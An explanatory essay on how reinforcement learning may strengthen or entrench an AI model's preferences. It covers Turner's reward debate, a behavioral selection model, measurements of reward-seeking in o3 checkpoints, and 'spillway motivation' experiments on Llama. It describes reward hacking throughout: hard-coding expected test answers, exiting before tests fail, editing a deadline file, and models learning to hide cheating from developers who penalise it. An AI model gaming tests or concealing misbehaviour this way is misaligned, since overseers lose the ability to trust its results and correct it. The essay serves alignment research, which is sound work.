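A model can stop asking for more time but keep its preference for it. A program can count requests because they are text, but the preference is a disposition to act in ways that get more time, and asking is only one of them. The bug-fixing model might also choose tasks with longer limits, skip slow tests, or edit the file that stores its deadline. The formula p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) predicts how the request changes, but predicting how the preference changes requires a theory of what reward does to the computations that produce the text, and researchers disagree about that.

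### What reward strengthens

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, which need not include any desire for reward. In Turner's example of eating pizza with friends, the taste triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to the meal, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Thoughts about reward itself get stronger only if the person was having them. Similarly, rewarding a robot for putting trash in a can strengthens its habits of recognising trash and picking it up. If the robot later discovers that pressing a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to do so.

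In November 2022 Turner withdrew the general claim that reward reinforces whatever computations came before it. In the revised post, Turner says reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation, and in doing so shapes the model's thinking. The post covers policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, but Turner had not yet analysed what changes when training starts from a pretrained language model.

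On this view, two rollouts can contain the same request but reinforce different tendencies. In one, the model asks for ten minutes because it has found the bug and needs time to write the fix. In the other, it asks because it avoids deadlines whenever it can. If only the first rollout passes, training strengthens the planning more than the dislike of deadlines.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made the main objection in the comments. If a model understands its situation well, choosing actions because they will lead to reward tends to score higher than trying to complete the task, so training should favour it over time. Turner and Steve Byrnes replied that a model may never try the actions that would teach it to want reward. A model that already cares about its task might foresee that some actions would change its values, and avoid them. Christiano answered that incomplete exploration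 protects the model only if reward matches task completion perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave an example of a mismatch, in which a model trained on human ratings can almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

Both sides accept that rewarding a model doesn't by definition make it want reward. In a later review of *Reward is not the optimization target*, Olli Järviniemi defended that point but added that models may still come to seek reward. A comment on *When is reward ever the optimization target* adds that even a simple training method can produce a model that internally runs its own procedure for optimising reward. Turner's argument therefore rules out the assumption that whatever a model receives in training becomes what it wants, but it doesn't establish that any particular preference is safe from reinforcement.

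### Which patterns gain influence

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) defines a cognitive pattern as any computation in an AI model that affects the model's actions. A pattern's influence is how much the model's actions depend on it. One could in principle measure this by comparing the model's output probabilities with the pattern enabled and disabled. A pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to select it.

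A preference can therefore gain influence without being a preference for reward. It only has to produce behaviour that earns reward. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could all score as high as possible in training:

- wanting reward, or something closely tied to being selected
- wanting some long-term outcome, and earning reward as a means to it
- having a patchwork of narrower drives that together produce high-reward behaviour

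All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so reward alone can't distinguish them. A wish for more time could easily be part of the patchwork.

The other half of the model is implicit priors, meaning all the factors other than selection that make some patterns more likely than others. Pretraining makes some motivations more available from the start. Simpler patterns may be easier to learn, and patterns that need less reasoning may be favoured because they are faster. A tendency that training never exercises may also fade. These priors still matter under selection because training usually stops well short of the best possible behaviour. For instance, many current AI models probably finish training without learning some ways to cheat that would earn more reward, because they never tried them.

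Mallen and Shlegeris concede that their model predicts little if each update depends heavily on the ones before it. Oliver Habryka noted in a comment on the post that their model also leaves out reflection, through which a capable AI might revise its own motives.

### Applying this to a granted preference

The obvious reason not to worry is that, by Cheng and colleagues' covariance rule, a preference equally active in every rollout should cancel, just as a request does. But a request in every rollout doesn't guarantee an equally active preference in every rollout. Take eight rollouts that all ask for time, of which five pass. In four of them the preference has a strength of 0.9, and all four pass. In the other four it has a strength of 0.5, and one passes. The advantages of the first four add up to +1.5 and those of the others to −1.5, so the push on the preference is

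(0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1.5) / 8 = +0.075

A preference can strengthen even when the pushes on its request cancel exactly. The pushes on the preference also may not cancel exactly, because the second term of the Price equation, which is zero for a request, can be nonzero for a pattern of internal activity.

A preference can also get stronger by improving the model's work. In the example, if the model fixes bugs more carefully when it wants enough time, training will tend to strengthen that desire as well as the care. If the developer donates to charity only when the tests pass, a model that wants donations has a reason to pass them, so training favours wanting donations. The model doesn't have that reason if the developer donates whatever the result.

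*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI and Apollo Research, provides the closest evidence. It measures how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, while another authority, such as the user, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The more a model sides with its grader, the more the two copies' code differs.

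Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints. It stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In a separate check on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, the difference was 33 points for the original and 86 for a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat for reward. The difference changed much less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5.

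So training can strengthen something like a wish for a high score even if the model never asks for one. The method doesn't show whether the model wants the score for its own sake or as a means to something else. The o3 result also doesn't isolate the cause, since it comes from one run, with no comparison run with a different reward.

Penalising a request may remove the request but leave the preference behind it. Suppose the preference is active in half of all rollouts, the model makes the request in 80% of those and in none of the others, and each request lowers the score by 0.3. Rollouts with the preference then score 0.24 lower on average, which gives a push of −0.06 on the preference. If the model learns to make the request in only 5% of the rollouts where the preference is active, the push shrinks to −0.004. The penalty then has almost no effect on the preference, which may be nearly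 as common as before.

Whether the preference or the request fades first depends on which is easier for training to change. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may only change a model's beliefs about what the grader rewards. Alex Mallen's proposal for Redwood Research describes a worse version, based on a scenario by Ajeya Cotra, in which developers repeatedly catch and penalise a model that cheats for reward, and each round selects for a model that hides its cheating better. But a preference that no longer affects the model's behaviour might fade, as Mallen and Shlegeris suggest for unused tendencies. The request rate could fall whether the preference persists or fades.

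Finally, a preference can change even when reward doesn't select for it. Chance can change it, as it can change a request, and so can training on other tasks or fine-tuning on transcripts. A reviewer may not notice the reasoning in a transcript that passes on the preference. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, a model cheated more after training on honest solutions. Only 20% of those transcripts pointed out that a test was wrong, and when one of the researchers read ten of the transcripts, seven looked innocent.

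### Training a model that is already satisfied

If a satisfied model tries less hard, developers might train it to work as well as before, since it already has the skills. But Mallen worries that this training might cause what he calls "hedonic adaptation", where the things developers can easily give the model no longer satisfy it, or it cares much less about losing them.

The covariance formula suggests how a preference could strengthen when its request does not. Suppose the promised payment satisfies the preference in half of the rollouts, where the model gives up after a few failed attempts and passes 50% of the time. In the other half, the preference remains unsatisfied, and the model keeps trying and passes 60% of the time. The covariance between remaining unsatisfied and passing is 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.025, so training pushes the model towards remaining unsatisfied, even though the reward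 does not measure satisfaction.

Developers could measure the model's preferences again and adjust the payments, which works if training has only changed which cheap things the model wants, but not if no cheap payment is enough any more. Mallen thinks there may be a basic conflict between making a model work hard and keeping it satisfied with cheap payments. Suppose that before training, the model considers getting caught 50 times as bad as a successful takeover would be good. To make it work hard, training may have to make it care a great deal about succeeding at the task, and losing its payment may matter less by comparison. This is a prediction about training, so it doesn't apply to a developer who satisfies a finished model and never trains on the results.

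### Spillway motivations

In *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation*, Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen propose deliberately strengthening a preference that is easy to satisfy. They are concerned about reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way the developer didn't intend, for example by writing code that just returns the answers the tests expect. Flawed tests will reinforce some motive for doing this, and that motive might be dangerous. Research on emergent misalignment has found that learning to reward hack can make a model misbehave in other ways too, apparently because it learned to associate these behaviours during pretraining.

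Woodruff and Mallen propose using a model's wish to score well on the current task to limit the harm from flawed rewards, much as a dam's spillway safely releases excess water. Before reinforcement learning, developers teach the model that it has this wish and may act on it during training. If flawed tests then reward a hack, the update should mostly strengthen this wish rather than something worse. In deployment, developers tell the model that it will receive the maximum score whatever it does, so hacking gains it nothing.

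The score is whatever the developers' scoring rule would give the output, not a number in a database. Woodruff and Mallen compare this to a student who can take pride in work that met the teacher's criteria even if the teacher wrote down the wrong mark. The model should also want no more than the maximum score, and only on the current task, and it has to believe developers when they promise the score.

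They see several ways for this to fail:

- The model may learn to hack by reflex. A model that automatically exits the program before the tests can fail isn't pursuing a score, so promising it one changes nothing.
- The wish may crowd out better motives, because wanting a high score is enough to do well in training. Further training in good behaviour might then teach the model only to look good for the score.
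- The model may come to associate its skills with chasing a score, and stop using them fully once the score is certain.
- Teaching the model about the wish may make it hack earlier and more often during training.

*Early-stage empirical work on "spillway motivations"* (2026) reports the first experiments. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B with GRPO on 93 programming problems. Each problem had one wrong test, so a correct solution earned no reward. The prompt showed all the tests, and the model could get full reward by writing the expected answers into its code.

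Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI with a mild, easily satisfied wish for a high score, and then, as a warm start, on 200 examples in which an unsatisfied PRISM-4 decides to hack. During reinforcement learning, they told the model in its prompt that it was unsatisfied, but at test time they told it that it was satisfied.

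The comparison was with inoculation prompting, which tells the model to reward hack during training in the hope that it won't do so without the instruction. A general prompt asked for reward hacking without specifying a method, while a specific one told the model to write in the answers.

| Training method | Approximate hacking rate at test time |
|---|---|
| Spillway, with warm start | 10% |
| Spillway, without warm start | 100% |
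| Best general inoculation prompt | 50% |
| Specific inoculation prompt | 0% |

The comparison between the methods is unequal because only the spillway models got extra training before reinforcement learning. The specific prompt did best, but it requires developers to know the hack in advance, and if they do, they could probably detect and penalise it. The warm start also benefited from this knowledge, since its examples used the same kind of hack as the later training.

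It is also unclear why the spillway model hacked less. After the warm start it already hacked about 40% of the time when unsatisfied and almost never when satisfied, so it had less to learn from reinforcement learning. The researchers think this explains part of the result, though some of their 95 runs didn't fit the pattern. Commenters pointed out that the model might simply have learned to hack under one prompt and not under another. To test this, the researchers could train and test with two prompts unrelated to satisfaction, or change only the few words about whether the model is satisfied. One commenter also asked for a run with the warm start but without the PRISM-4 documents.

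The evaluation used only ten problems. Every training problem was flawed, so the experiment couldn't show whether a satisfied model keeps useful skills it learned while unsatisfied. The model also hadn't learned quite the right preference. When unsatisfied, it hacked even simple problems with correct tests, where an honest solution would have earned full marks.

### Entrenching a preference and making it matter less

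The argument that satisfying a preference entrenches it mostly concerns training. A model that is refused more time may look for a way round the limit and fail, and training on those failures weakens the preference. Granting the time removes the failures, and if the extra time also helps the model pass, training on the successes strengthens the preference. This can happen even if the grant doesn't reinforce the request. Training for effort may then favour the rollouts in which the model is hardest to satisfy. In the spillway experiment, the researchers deliberately reinforced acting on the wish for score, and hacking by the unsatisfied model rose from about 40% to about 100%.

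The argument that satisfying a preference makes it matter less is about how the model behaves once the preference is satisfied. Mallen compares a model that wants reward to a hungry dog. The dog works well for food while the trainer is watching, but is much less help when the trainer can't see it or food is lying around. Developers will want models to do research that humans can't easily check, which is like the dog working where the trainer can't see it.

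These two claims can both be true. As a simple picture, suppose a model chooses the action with the highest value of

w × score + helpfulness

where w is how much it cares about the score. Training can raise or lower w. A promise made in use leaves w alone and makes the score the same for every action.

Let w be 10. A hack scores 1 and has a helpfulness of 0. An honest attempt fails the flawed tests, so it scores 0, but it has a helpfulness of 0.8. Without a promise, the hack is worth 10 to the model and the honest attempt 0.8. If the model is certain to get a score of 1 either way, the hack is still worth 10, but the honest attempt is worth 10.8. The model then chooses the honest attempt, even though it cares far more about the score than about helpfulness.

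But if the model thinks there is a 10% chance that an honest attempt won't get the promised score, that attempt is worth only 9.8, and it hacks. If w were 1, the same doubt wouldn't change its choice, because the honest attempt would be worth 1.7 and the hack 1. The more training has strengthened the preference, the more the developer depends on the model believing the promise. If training has reduced the weight on helpfulness to nothing, the model has no reason to prefer the honest attempt even with the promise.

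To find out whether granting a preference in training has entrenched it, a developer would therefore have to test the model both with the promise in place and with it withdrawn. A better test than counting requests is to measure how much task success the model gives up to get what it wants when it has no opportunity to ask.
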